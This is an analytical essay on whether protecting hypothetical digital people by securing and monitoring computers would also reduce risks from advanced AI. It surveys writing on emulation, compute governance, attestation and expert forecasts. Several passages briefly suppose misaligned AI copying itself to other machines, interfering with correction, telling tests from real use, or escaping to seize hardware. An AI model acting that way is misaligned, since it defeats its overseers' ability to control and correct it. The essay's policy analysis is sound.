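# Would Securing and Monitoring Computers to Protect Digital People Reduce the Risks from Advanced AI?

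## What are digital people, and what does it mean to secure or monitor a computer?

A digital person is a mind that runs as software and has the moral standing of a human being, though none exists today. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropy executive who writes about long-run technological change, explained the idea for general readers in two blog posts in July 2021. If digital people ever existed, they would live on the computers that ran them, and society might guard and inspect those computers to protect them. Advanced AI runs on much the same machines, so these precautions might also make AI less dangerous.

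### Karnofsky's digital people

In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky imagines a computer simulation of a particular person in a virtual environment. The simulation reacts to virtual hunger, weather or an inbox just as the original person would, and it could hold a job by sending email, joining video calls or steering a robot body. A copied human brain is only the easiest case to picture. His companion post, *Digital People FAQ*, extends the term to roughly any digital entity that has moral value and human rights and can deal with its surroundings at least as skilfully as people do today. Moral value and human rights are what matter for questions of protection, since a digital person of modest abilities could suffer as badly as a gifted one.

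Three properties set digital people apart from other people. The first is that anyone who holds a digital person's file can copy it instantly and exactly. Karnofsky focuses mostly on what copying would do for the economy: a digital person might make hundreds of copies to try different approaches to a problem, then keep the most successful. But each copy would also be a person with its own rights. Someone who released the file publicly would let every server owner create and mistreat another copy, possibly without the original ever knowing.

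The second is speed. Karnofsky, drawing on Robin Hanson's book *Age of Em*, supposes that digital people might run thousands or millions of times faster than biological humans, or more slowly to save money. At a thousand times normal speed, a year of experience takes under nine hours, and at a million times, about half a minute. A great deal could therefore happen to a digital person before anyone outside the computer noticed.

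The third property is control of the surroundings. A program generates the signals for everything digital people see or feel, so whoever runs the program has, in Karnofsky's words, "almost unlimited control over them". That person could abolish hunger and cancer, or block the signals that correspond to a punch, but could also experiment on the inhabitants or force them to work. A ruler could even program a community to reset to an earlier state whenever he was about to lose power.

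Karnofsky relies on law to protect digital people. In the hopeful scenario of the *Digital People FAQ*, servers stay in private hands, but each digital person starts with a prepaid contract that guarantees decades of existence, and the server's owner may not change the environment significantly without the inhabitants' consent. In the dystopian version, owners may run whatever they like. The scenario leaves open how an outsider would check which regime a server was under.

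### Emulations and AI systems

Whole brain emulation means copying the working structure of a particular brain into software, called an emulation, that behaves as that brain would. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes three stages. Researchers record the activity of a living brain, slice and image the preserved tissue to map its wiring, and then fit a computer model to both sets of data.

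They also distinguish emulation from simulation more sharply than Karnofsky does. A simulation matches the original's outputs by any means, while an emulation produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. In their example, a language model that has learned from somebody's diary may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. But if it is asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that there was none.

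The distinction matters morally because Karnofsky's arguments for consciousness support only emulations. In one, he imagines having each neuron in his brain replaced with an electronic device that sends exactly the same signals. His behaviour would never change, and since noticing a loss of vividness would change it (he might remark on it), he concludes that he would notice nothing. By the end, his mind would be running on hardware. In the other, he imagines talking with a digital copy of himself, which insists that it is conscious for the same reasons he does. Both arguments assume that the digital version keeps the inner workings of the original mind. A diary-trained imitator would also insist that it is conscious, but for quite different reasons, so neither argument supports its claim.

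Unlike emulations, today's AI systems are networks of simple units, only loosely inspired by neurons, that acquire their abilities from large quantities of text, images and other data. Some of them may still come to matter morally. The term "digital mind" covers any software system, including an emulation, that might be conscious or otherwise matter morally. The median participant in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, put the probability that computers could in principle have subjective experience at 90%. Philosophers of mind were more divided in a 2020 survey that *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) cites. About 50% of them accepted or leaned towards consciousness in future AI systems, and 22% rejected it or leaned against it.

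Some of the doubters hold that consciousness needs a living body or brain, which would rule out consciousness in emulations and anything else in silicon. Karnofsky calls this position fringe, though he admits he is relying on his impression of the field. The survey asked about AI systems rather than detailed copies of brains, so it does not refute him, but 22% is still a lot of doubt about conscious machines.

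An emulation has a simpler claim to moral status than an AI system does, because it works as a particular human being's brain did, and nobody disputes that human being's moral status. An AI system has no such original, so the case for its moral status has to come from theory. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) reviews the literature on AI consciousness, including a 2024 argument by Long, Sebo and others that there is a realistic chance of conscious or robustly agentic AI in the near future. *Artificial Persons* (2026) argues that even a system with no experience could have a claim to moral status because of its higher capacities.

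### What a large AI computer is

Compute is the field's word for chips and the calculations they perform. The unit of calculation is the FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on a chip. Engineers measure a chip's speed in FLOP per second and a training run's size in total FLOP. According to *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), chips sit in servers, servers sit in racks, and fast connections join many racks into a cluster that can work on a single problem. A data centre is a building or campus that houses one or more clusters and supplies power, cooling and guards.

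One company can own a data center's building and another the machines in it, and the owner of the machines can rent them out over the internet to a cloud customer, who decides what they compute. At New Carlisle, Indiana, for example, Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses them. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* that the site has the computing capacity of about 818,000 Nvidia H100 chips, cost $39.3 billion and can draw 1,037 megawatts, compared with an average of about 800 for the city of San Diego. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts New Carlisle first in the world as of November 2026, though Epoch AI ranks another American site, Colossus 2, higher by computing capacity. Epoch AI bases these estimates on satellite images, permits and company statements,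 and expects about four in five of its power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Developers use such sites to train models and to run them, which engineers call inference. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the main stage of training takes weeks or months and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training produces a file of numbers, the model weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. Running a single copy takes far fewer chips than training, but serving millions of customers at once takes many more. When Amazon announced in October 2025 that Claude was running on a million of its chips, Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that most of them were doing inference.

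An emulation would need no training in this sense, because the scanned brain supplies the structure. How much computing power it would need to run is very uncertain. Karnofsky cites a best guess of 10^15 FLOP per second to reproduce what a human brain does with its inputs, and a high estimate of 10^22. Epoch puts New Carlisle at about 1.6 × 10^21 low-precision operations per second. That is enough raw processing power for more than 1.5 million human minds on the best guess, but only about a sixth of what one mind would need on the high estimate. Emulations would also need memory and fast connections between chips, which Zanichelli and colleagues find now limit mammal-sized brain models more than processing power does.

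### Security and monitoring

Compute security means stopping people or programs from using, copying or altering what is on a computer without its controller's permission. Compute monitoring means letting someone other than the controller learn what the computer is used for.

Fences, guards and good locks protect a data centre from thieves equally well whether its tenant is forecasting the weather, training a dangerous model or tormenting a digital person, and they don't reveal to outsiders which of these is happening. Epoch's satellite pictures show roughly how big a site is and when a new building comes into use, but they provide no security. They are also a limited form of monitoring, because a site can run many jobs at once for several customers without any change visible from above.

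So security protects whatever the controller wants to do with the computer. If the controller is doing wrong, only monitoring or a confession will reveal it.

Some technologies could be used for both securing and monitoring computers. One is attestation, in which a chip proves cryptographically which software it is running. The chip takes a digital fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs it with a key built into the hardware. A distant party then checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expected. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) describes the result as proof that a machine is running specific code in an unmodified state. This helps security by exposing tampering. For monitoring, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that chips sign certificates stating which code and data produced a given AI model, so that one country could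 check another's claims.

Confidential computing is hardware that keeps data encrypted while in use, so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. This lets a cloud customer run a secret model on a rented chip without trusting the chip's owner. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) notes that Microsoft already sells such a service and publishes a list of approved software that customers can check the attestation against. Combined with attestation, confidential computing would let a developer prove one fact about a computing job to a regulator and keep the rest private.

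Both are weaker in practice than their definitions suggest. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that designers built these protected zones to resist hostile software, not someone with physical access to the chip, and a machine's owner has that access. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that confidential computing on AI chips does not yet support jobs spread over many chips, whereas the largest training runs need hundreds or thousands working together.

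A compute threshold is a legal cutoff, an amount of training compute or a cluster size above which duties or inspections apply. Lawmakers who want to find the most capable models without examining every computer can set a threshold, such as 10^26 FLOP, and require anyone who exceeds it to report or submit to tests. Running at the full rate Epoch estimates, New Carlisle would exceed that threshold in about 17 hours, though real jobs would take longer because they run well below the theoretical maximum.

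### Four dangers from advanced AI

"The risks from advanced AI" is too vague to test any measure against, because security that keeps out intruders does nothing about a careless owner. Four dangers need to be considered separately.

- Outsiders might steal an AI system and misuse it. A criminal group or a foreign intelligence service that copies the weights gets the model without paying to train it, and can then strip out its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals and state-associated attackers already use AI in their cyber operations.

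- A reckless developer might build or release something dangerous without meaning any harm. The pace of the industry, the same report warns, can press companies to put speed ahead of managing risk.

- An AI system might act without authorization. A misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, could copy itself to other machines or interfere with efforts to correct it. Testing may not give enough warning, since models have become more likely to tell a test from real use.

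- The people who control AI might use it to seize power. Governments and companies have always depended on soldiers, officials and engineers who can refuse an order. A group that could replace them with obedient AI systems would no longer need their consent, and the group might well be the lawful owner of every machine involved.

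## How would concern for digital people lead to safer AI?

The argument is that society would secure and police computers for the sake of the people living on them, and that anyone building dangerous AI on the same machines would run into the same locks and inspectors. It could work even if hardly anyone were worried about AI. Written out in full, it has five premises:

1. Digital people would be gravely exposed to theft, alteration and hidden abuse.
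2. Their exposure would create a demand for secured and policed computers.
3. Governments and companies would meet that demand before anyone built dangerous AI.
4. The resulting system would cover dangerous AI projects and constrain them.
5. The side effects of the system would not cancel the gain.

If all five premises are true, protecting digital people reduces the risks from advanced AI. The premise about side effects is necessary because protection can also increase those risks. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, want AI development to avoid both unaligned systems that threaten humanity and the mistreatment of systems that merit moral consideration. A measure against one of these dangers might well worsen the other.

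The argument depends on every premise, so small doubts add up. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give the whole argument about a one in three chance. That estimate is a bit low, because partial success would also help. A system that came too late to catch the first dangerous AI might still catch later ones, provided the first had not left people unable to run it.

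The demand for "secured and policed" computers combines two demands. Fear of theft leads to compute security, which the computer's owner wants as much as the digital person does. Fear of hidden abuse leads to compute monitoring, because the abuser may be the owner. Evidence that digital people would fear theft is therefore only evidence that security would improve, which would benefit a reckless AI developer as much as anyone else.

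### Bostrom and Shulman's case for governing hardware

The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the researcher Carl Shulman made the main statement of the case in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), which they wrote while both worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They offer a long list of short claims "very tentatively" and say they are not ready to endorse them with confidence. Under security and stability, they write that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, which includes monitoring privately owned computers.

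Their first reason is the welfare of the minds themselves. Somebody could create, imprison, mistreat, copy or murder a digital mind inside one machine, where nobody else would see it. Bostrom and Shulman therefore think society may need something like the services that protect children from abuse. The victims are similar, since both depend on the person who harms them and may be unable to complain. Gizmodo quotes Anders Sandberg, who studies emulation, as warning that an emulation with rights might still be "unable to express its wishes". But child protection workers rely heavily on reports from teachers, doctors and relatives who have seen the child, and nobody like that would see a mind sealed inside a private computer. Its protectors would have to look inside machines without waiting for a report, which is much more intrusive than child protection.

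Bostrom and Shulman's second reason is economic. A group of copies might earn their living from the skills they embody, and a state's wealth might consist largely of such minds, so a single act of piracy could ruin it. For the copies, piracy would amount to kidnapping and trafficking. This seems a better reason to expect action than the first, because it would worry finance ministries as well as humanitarians. However, it supports securing computers rather than inspecting them, since owners who have paid for valuable minds don't need to be told to guard them.

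They also say that misaligned or criminally inclined AIs might be highly dangerous in some phases of the transition to machine intelligence, and may need close surveillance. Finally, they say that ordinary laws, such as those setting minimum wages, requiring workplace safety and prohibiting drugs, would have to be enforced inside computers once most citizens lived there.

Bostrom and Shulman present the danger from AI as a further reason for the same monitoring. They do not say that concern for digital minds would lead to the monitoring and so make AI safer as a by-product. Their list supports a conclusion about what society ought to be able to do, whereas the argument under examination depends on a prediction about what people would demand and get. A government could agree with every item on the list and still do nothing. And if the danger from AI justifies close surveillance by itself,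 a sufficiently frightened society would set it up anyway, and concern for digital people would add support for the surveillance without being the reason it happened.

According to the *Propositions*, a very capable AI might be able to create conscious beings within its own thinking and abuse them there, which Bostrom calls mind crime. Protective rules may therefore have to monitor and restrict harms that take place entirely in an AI's private thoughts. An inspector enforcing such a rule would have to read the reasoning of the most capable systems, and would almost certainly notice a plan to escape. Similarly, some respondents to *Futures with Digital Minds* pointed out that methods for seeing what goes on inside an AI system could be used both to check that it is safe and to assess its welfare.

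Bostrom and Shulman also argue that if a company can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either give up one person, one vote or regulate the production of such minds. A universal basic income would also become unaffordable without limits on copying. To enforce these limits, officials would need to know which minds were running where, and it is hard to see how they could learn this without also learning where the large AI systems were.

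Bostrom and Shulman worry about computer security in a mostly digital society, where a breach could mean mass murder. Attackers could also have more to gain. A conqueror who massacres a human population destroys the country's production, but one who hacks or replaces a digital population and leaves the hardware intact takes the production over. Digital people would therefore give attackers a stronger motive as well as giving defenders more to protect, so computers might not end up safer than they are now. Bostrom and Shulman also expect that much of the harm might come from rare, enormous attacks that exploit a weakness many machines share. If so, years without a disaster would be poor evidence that the defences were adequate.

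Bostrom and Shulman also write that misaligned AIs might threaten civilization during a critical period before law enforcement can defend against them. Society may need extra measures in that period, such as regulating the creation of these AIs, and institutions able to regulate dangerous AI innovations may have to exist early in the transition or before it. This comes close to denying that protecting digital minds would be enough by itself. Bostrom and Shulman strongly support the claim that digital people would be vulnerable, and they give good reasons for wanting a system that also covers AI projects. The claims that the public would demand the system and that it would come first need support from other sources.

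How much hardware their principle covers depends on how much computing power a digital mind needs. On the best guess that Karnofsky cites for the brain's computing speed, a single Nvidia H100 chip has the raw speed for about two human minds. "Any hardware capable of housing such minds" would then include small office servers and, perhaps before long, home computers. An online essay, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, estimates that each emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s or their equivalent. If that is right, the principle would cover only large data centres, and a small inspectorate could visit them all.

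Both estimates pose some difficulty for the argument. If emulating a person takes little computing power, hidden abuse is a threat everywhere, but preventing it would mean policing nearly every computer. If emulation takes a lot of computing power, policing is easy and covers exactly the sites where developers train large AI models. But a lone sadist then can't afford the hardware to emulate a victim, so the fear of abuse that was supposed to motivate the policing is much weaker.

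### Earlier arguments about emulation

In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) supposes that people learn to copy brains into computers, creating "uploads", before they learn to design human-level AI. If pirates stole even one copy of an upload, he writes, they might torture millions of copies into slave labour in hidden places, leaving no physical trace of the torture. He therefore expects uploads to be "somewhat paranoid about security". They might prefer to live in physical bodies, with skulls that self-destruct when someone breaks in, and they might refuse to travel as data over a network without strong cryptography.

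Individuals take these precautions for themselves. A self-destructing skull protects its wearer but doesn't secure any other computer. Hanson doesn't claim that upload security would make AI safer, and he doubts that even a world government could prevent covert copying, because copiers could use cryptography to hide. He proposes keeping peace with uploads by integrating them, letting them work, lend and trade through the same institutions as everyone else. He says in a footnote that a similar argument applies to AIs capable of wanting to revolt. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes a related case that giving digital people rights could lower the risk of a takeover by offering them attractive alternatives to violence and deception. It acknowledges that some rights could make a takeover easier by giving digital people more legitimate power. Both works seek safety by changing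 digital minds' incentives, whereas the security argument would work by limiting what those minds or their owners can do.

If Hanson is right about the economics of uploads, the demand for security would last longer than the demand for monitoring. He expects wages to fall as uploads copy themselves, and selection to favour those whose values bring their lineage the highest financial return. Such uploads might come to regard the death of a copy as no worse than being too drunk to remember a party. They would presumably still pay to keep pirates out, since a stolen copy would compete with them for wages, but it is less clear that they would pay to find out whether a stranger was suffering on somebody else's server.

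Anna Salamon, working with Shulman, considered the reverse arrangement, in which digital people are the guards. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, she discusses whether emulation would make it safer to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. She thinks it probably would. Emulations behave roughly like people, so society could design institutions for them before they existed, which is hard to do for an AI whose character nobody can foresee.

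Emulations could also allow more time for safety work. Salamon estimates that the United States was four years ahead of the next country in developing the atomic bomb. If the leading project in an AI race had the same lead and reached emulation first, and its emulations ran a thousand times faster than biological people, they would have four thousand years of working time to design safety measures. In a shorter abstract, *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon adds that fast emulations in many copies would find it easier to monitor later, less humanlike AIs. They would also have a lot of thinking time for each unit of computing power, which should favour AI designs based on deep theory over those that rely on brute force.

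Salamon hopes for some safety from control over the emulations themselves, a related argument that is in tension with the one about security. A project could test a person, restart them from the beginning, test them again and fit them into a carefully designed role. Salamon illustrates this with a picture of the Panopticon, a prison design in which a hidden guard can watch every inmate. She allows that moral objections might prevent it. A society that policed computers to protect digital people would surely raise those objections, since restarting someone at will is one of the abuses the police would look for. Salamon also warns that copies of a single upload could band together and take over by hacking, in which case the guards would need to be monitored too.

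Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes emulation, makes a much simpler argument. It claims that enormous power consumption and suspicious hardware purchases would expose an emulated person bent on destruction, unless he were running in one of a few giant data centres, which it describes as constantly monitored. High power consumption is weak evidence of what computers are doing, and the argument would apply equally to an AI project, whether or not there were digital people to protect.

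Among the earlier writers, Peter Eckersley and Anders Sandberg came closest to making computer security the central issue. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (2014), they conclude that the danger depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They frame this in terms of property rights in CPU cycles (processor time). Emulation looks comparatively safe if the owner of a processor can actually prevent others from using it, but is more likely to destabilize relations between states if processor time is easy to steal. Whether researchers should publish their methods depends on the same condition. Openness makes emulation safer if the computers that run it can be kept secure, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is "deep and unavoidable". They tentatively favour openness.

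They discuss the danger from emulation and don't argue that protecting emulations would make other AI safe, but their condition exposes a weakness in the five premises. If attackers have a permanent advantage, digital people would be highly exposed and desperate for protection that nobody could provide. If good security is cheap and easy, AI projects could have it too, but digital people would never be exposed enough to start a campaign. The argument works best if computers are insecure by default but become secure once society spends heavily on them. That may well be the case, but it is an extra assumption, and the exposure of digital people is not evidence for it. A contributor to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a thread on a science-fiction forum, also raises the possibility that a highly competent AI could arrive before emulations do and find it fairly easy to hack or enslave them.

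Bostrom weighed the case for emulation before AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and a reading group's notes, *Superintelligence 27*, summarise what he found. He considers three supposed benefits and doubts each of them:

- People understand how emulations perform better than they understand AI. But they would know much less about emulations that someone had modified, and designers can build an AI with the aim of understanding it.
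- Emulations would inherit human values. But a copy might be good enough to do a job without being good enough to preserve the original's values, and human beings are often not very nice.
- The rise to superhuman intelligence might be slower, which would help people keep control. But it isn't clear why it would be slower, and a slow rise makes it likelier that several rival powers emerge, which Bostrom thinks bad.

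Even if the benefits are real, emulation would only be the first of two transitions, because other kinds of AI could still follow. The second transition might be gentler than it would be without emulations, because emulations would already be numerous and fast, and the gap between the new AI and those trying to control it would be smaller. Bostrom concludes that emulation probably lowers the risk from the first transition, but that its effect on the total risk from both is unclear.

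The closest any of this comes to policing computers is a remark that the more hardware there is when machine intelligence arrives, the less chance there may be of limiting how much of it an AI can reach. A society with millions of digital people would have built many computers to house them, so an escaped AI would have more to seize. That society would need correspondingly better security just to be as safe as one without digital people.

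### From exposure to demand

If digital people ever exist, it is hard to dispute that they would be gravely vulnerable to abuse. This follows almost directly from two properties Karnofsky describes, that they could be copied instantly and that the operator would control their surroundings. Engineers might find ways to make some minds difficult to copy or tamper with, as Hanson imagined, but an abuser could look for a less protected victim or create one.

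*Digital minds must be protected from torture*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies sadism as a motive for abusing digital minds. Some people already describe online how much they enjoy putting characters generated by language models through gory or stressful scenarios. The post takes no position on whether that is wrong today. It warns that crimes of extreme sadism could become as easy to commit as distributing child pornography is now, against minds that somebody could engineer to suffer more than any animal can.

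The post also reports the obvious objection that people can already torture animals in secret without much difficulty, and responds that digital suffering could be more intense and might last longer. That is a fair answer about how bad the abuse would be, but it gives little support to the claim that society would start inspecting computers, since secret cruelty to animals hasn't persuaded many people to let inspectors into their homes.

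In an older online discussion of this difficulty, one participant proposed an association to prevent the torture of emulations. Anyone who accepted its rules could join. Members would deal only with one another and submit to random surprise inspections of their computers, and the association would expel anyone it caught mistreating an emulation. It would also use violence to stop outsiders from acquiring the technology to make emulations. The argument requires a similar combination of inspection and exclusion on a larger scale.

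A critic replied that the association would achieve little without a substantial consensus against torturing emulations. Members would have to gain more from each other's company than they lost by shunning everyone else, and the association would have to win its fights. Another participant took up this reply and rewrote the rules for homes. Members would accept surprise inspections to check on their children, spouses, elderly relatives and pets, and would use violence to stop non-members from living with anyone or keeping a pet. This participant did not expect to see such an association any time soon. When somebody suggested that it already exists and is called government, others pointed out that the police need a reason to suspect abuse before entering a home, which is very different from living under the constant possibility of an audit.

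This seems to me the most damaging point against the demand premise, because a lack of moral agreement can hardly be the obstacle. Almost everyone condemns child abuse, but that consensus does not extend to random searches of family homes. Digital people would probably get less sympathy than children at first, with many citizens doubting that they feel anything. So it would be rash to expect general inspection of home computers on their behalf.

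People accept unannounced health inspections of restaurants that nobody suspects of anything, and routine international inspections of nuclear plants, because the premises are commercial and the operators have chosen a business that can hurt others. A data centre where a company housed thousands of digital people for a fee would fit this pattern fairly well, unlike a home. The demand premise is therefore much more plausible for large commercial sites than for private machines. This helps the argument that protecting digital people would make AI safer, since developers train the most capable AI at large sites, but digital people on private machines would probably be less protected.

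Even willing inspectors would need to know what they were looking for, which would be harder than looking for mice in a kitchen. In the same discussion, one participant asked how an inspector could verify that someone had chosen to spend time in a harsh simulation. Another doubted that anyone could define torture for an emulation, or find out whether a program amounted to torture without running it.

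There is hardly any demand at present for securing computers to protect digital people. In Dragonsphere Report's *Pre-Investigation into Security Requirements for Future Brain Emulations*, a newsletter writer describes trying to learn enough about information security to prevent "hell simulations", but admits that nobody yet knows what an emulation would look like. One enthusiast proves little either way, and public feeling could change quickly once a digital person could give interviews. For now, a campaign would need allies. According to the forum post on torture, full prevention seems to require intensive monitoring, which could harm privacy and concentrate power, but biosecurity might eventually need such monitoring too.

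People working on AI safety are even more natural allies, and they may turn out to have more influence than advocates for digital people. Respondents to *Futures with Digital Minds* suggested that institutions set up to oversee AI safety could expand to cover the welfare of digital minds. That would be good for digital minds, but it reverses the order of events the argument relies on, because fear of AI would have led to the monitoring, which would only later protect digital people.

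### Emulation research and the speed of AI

Research that helps create digital people may also hasten dangerous AI. Salamon names three inputs to emulation: computer hardware, brain imaging and computational neuroscience. She thinks computational neuroscience is the most likely bottleneck, and she admits that all three also speed up AI that borrows from the brain. Bostrom has the same worry about "neuromorphic" AI, which imitates some of the brain's methods without copying any particular person.

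Critics of emulation research argue that researchers will produce partial emulations, such as an accurate model of how a neuron learns, before they can emulate a whole brain. AI developers could use these years before any digital person existed. Researchers may also be tempted to use machine learning to fill gaps in their measurements of the brain, and the result could be capable but no longer reliably human. On this view, emulation research does harm until it succeeds completely, which most projects never do.

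The size of this spillover depends on how much AI developers still have to learn from brains. They have built today's most capable systems with only loose inspiration from neurons, so it may be small. Even if it is large, the objection is to speeding up emulation in the hope that better policing will follow, since this could leave the police less time to prepare. Securing and monitoring computers does not require speeding up emulation, so the objection does not apply to it.

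## Would the concern come soon enough and be strong enough?

Concern for digital people can make the first dangerous AI safer only if it gets computers secured and policed before that AI exists. Most experts who have considered the order of events expect human-level AI to arrive before digital minds of any kind.

### When experts expect digital minds

The most detailed forecasts come from *Futures with Digital Minds*, for which Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025. They recruited 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers and other academics, seven professional forecasters and four people who claimed no particular expertise. They told respondents to count a computer system as a digital mind only if it could have subjective experiences and could be benefited or harmed roughly as much as a typical human.

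The median respondent gave a 20% chance that somebody would create a digital mind by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. For 2040, the median was about 50% among both the digital minds researchers and the AI specialists, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and only 15% among the forecasters. There were only seven forecasters, but they have the most practice at this kind of question. Caviola and Saad also warn that they probably recruited too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. But they cite a larger and more representative survey by Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, in which AI researchers and the American public both gave a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050.

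Respondents also estimated the chance that digital minds would arrive before AGI, which the survey defined as AI that matches or outperforms humans at almost all economically valuable tasks. The median was 27.5%, and many answers were close to zero. Some respondents wrote that companies have stronger reasons to build AGI than to create minds, and that most valuable work may not require consciousness. AGI would also make digital minds easier to create. One respondent was suspicious of this consensus because people had expected digital minds to come first until large language models appeared, and may have raised their standard for what counts as a mind each time an AI system did something that used to seem to need one.

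Respondents doubted that emulations would be the first digital minds. They thought brain simulations were the most likely kind of computer system to be capable of experience in principle, with a median estimate of 88%, compared with 70% for systems built by machine learning. But they gave brain simulations only a 15% chance of being the first digital minds, compared with 50% for machine learning. One respondent cited the Human Brain Project, a ten-year European programme that ended in 2023, as an example of brain simulation failing to deliver on its promises.

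The obstacle to digital minds that respondents mentioned most often, by a wide margin, was an earlier catastrophe, such as human extinction or loss of control. This is a problem for the argument that protecting digital people would prevent such catastrophes, because in some futures the catastrophe would happen first and there would never be any digital people to protect.

The time available depends on when AGI arrives, and respondents disagreed about that. Some expected AI far beyond human ability between 2030 and 2040, while others thought AGI would come either soon or not for a long time. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, treats AGI by 2027 as a real possibility, though he also describes experts as expecting it "in the coming decades". If the fast forecasts are right, AGI will arrive many years before there is an even chance, by the survey's estimate, that a single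 digital mind exists. If AGI takes until 2050 or later, it could arrive at about the same time as the first digital minds, and a political movement for them might have a chance to make a difference, though it would still need time to grow and win.

### How far brain emulation has got

Nobody can emulate a brain without first mapping it. Zanichelli and colleagues found complete maps of the neurons and their connections only for very small animals, such as the roundworm and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped in such detail was about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. The cost per neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first roundworm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. But a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so even at the zebrafish price a map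 would cost more than $8 trillion.

Mapping a mouse brain would be much cheaper. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, of $200–300 million for the images and another $7–21 billion for people to correct the software's tracing of the neurons. AI has since taken over much of the correcting. Zanichelli and colleagues think this has cut the cost of correction to about the cost of taking the images, at least for samples of around a cubic millimetre.

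A map also leaves out most of what each neuron does with the signals it receives. Researchers record living brains to learn this, but nobody has captured individual signals from more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. Physical limits will probably prevent this in mammals for the foreseeable future. Anyone emulating a human would have to infer the behaviour of most neurons from their structure, and nobody yet knows how to do that reliably.

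Recent work on fruit flies shows that a fly's wiring can guide a simulated body to odours without training. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, turned a map of one fly's brain and nerve cord into a network of 172,433 simple model neurons and connected it to a simulated body. Odours set the firing of the network's sensory neurons, and the firing of its motor neurons moved the legs. Twenty simulated flies, each with its own starting conditions, walked through nine arenas with 32 sources of odour hidden behind walls. They reached 95% of the sources. When the researchers shuffled the connections but kept the number and type for each neuron, the flies reached 18%. When they replayed the original leg movements with the senses switched off, the flies reached 2%.

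So the flies did depend on the measured wiring and on what they sensed. But the network also had alarming faults, and a human emulation with faults like these would hardly be a faithful copy of anyone. In a living fly, an odour activates 5–10% of the cells that store memories of smells. In the network it activated 68% of them, and they kept firing after the odour had gone, until the researchers reduced one class of connection to 15% of its strength. The researchers also tested 15 pathways whose function in real flies is known, and only seven worked as they should. In one that failed, the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump could not drive the jump muscle's neuron, because the map had left out an electrical connection between them.

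Public claims have gone beyond what this work has achieved. In early 2026 a co-founder of Eon Systems, an American start-up, announced that the company had emulated a fly's brain in a virtual body. The company planned to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years and eventually a human brain, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Eon Systems' own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes something much more modest. The company combined existing models so that a handful of neurons steer a body whose walking software had learned by imitating real flies. It called the fly's vision "somewhat decorative" because it had little effect on behaviour.

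The essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* objects that much of the field had thought a genuine fly upload was decades away, and that a video was not enough to prove one. In *The digital sphinx*, researchers attached a roundworm's wiring to a simulated fly's body and trained the software between them to produce walking. If training can make a simulated fly walk using a worm's wiring, walking is poor evidence that anyone has emulated a fly. Minnick and colleagues avoid much of this problem by training nothing and comparing the real wiring with a shuffled version.

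*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* suggests that emulations of small animal brains, those with fewer than a million neurons, could arrive within the decade for a few hundred million dollars. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's. Bradley and Saad think detailed human emulations may not be feasible for decades, if ever, though they note that AI could automate parts of the research.

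With enough automation, human emulations could follow highly capable AI quite quickly. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that chemically preparing the tissue would take at least several weeks however good the robots were, and that the time needed for the other steps would depend mainly on how much equipment was available. But the emulations would still come too late to help with the arrival of the AI that made them possible.

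Emulation could come first if governments held AI back. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that the technology would mature in time only with a global moratorium on AI, which its author considers unlikely. In a story that Bradley and Saad use to illustrate their ethical argument, AI causes a series of catastrophes in the late 2030s, and governments ban any system more advanced than the best of 2030. Researchers then turn to emulation, and by 2080 it is the most promising route to AGI. But governments could hardly enforce such a ban without checking what people were doing with large computers. So if digital people do arrive in time, governments will probably already have built much of the system for securing and monitoring computers because they feared AI, before concern for digital people could lead them to build it.

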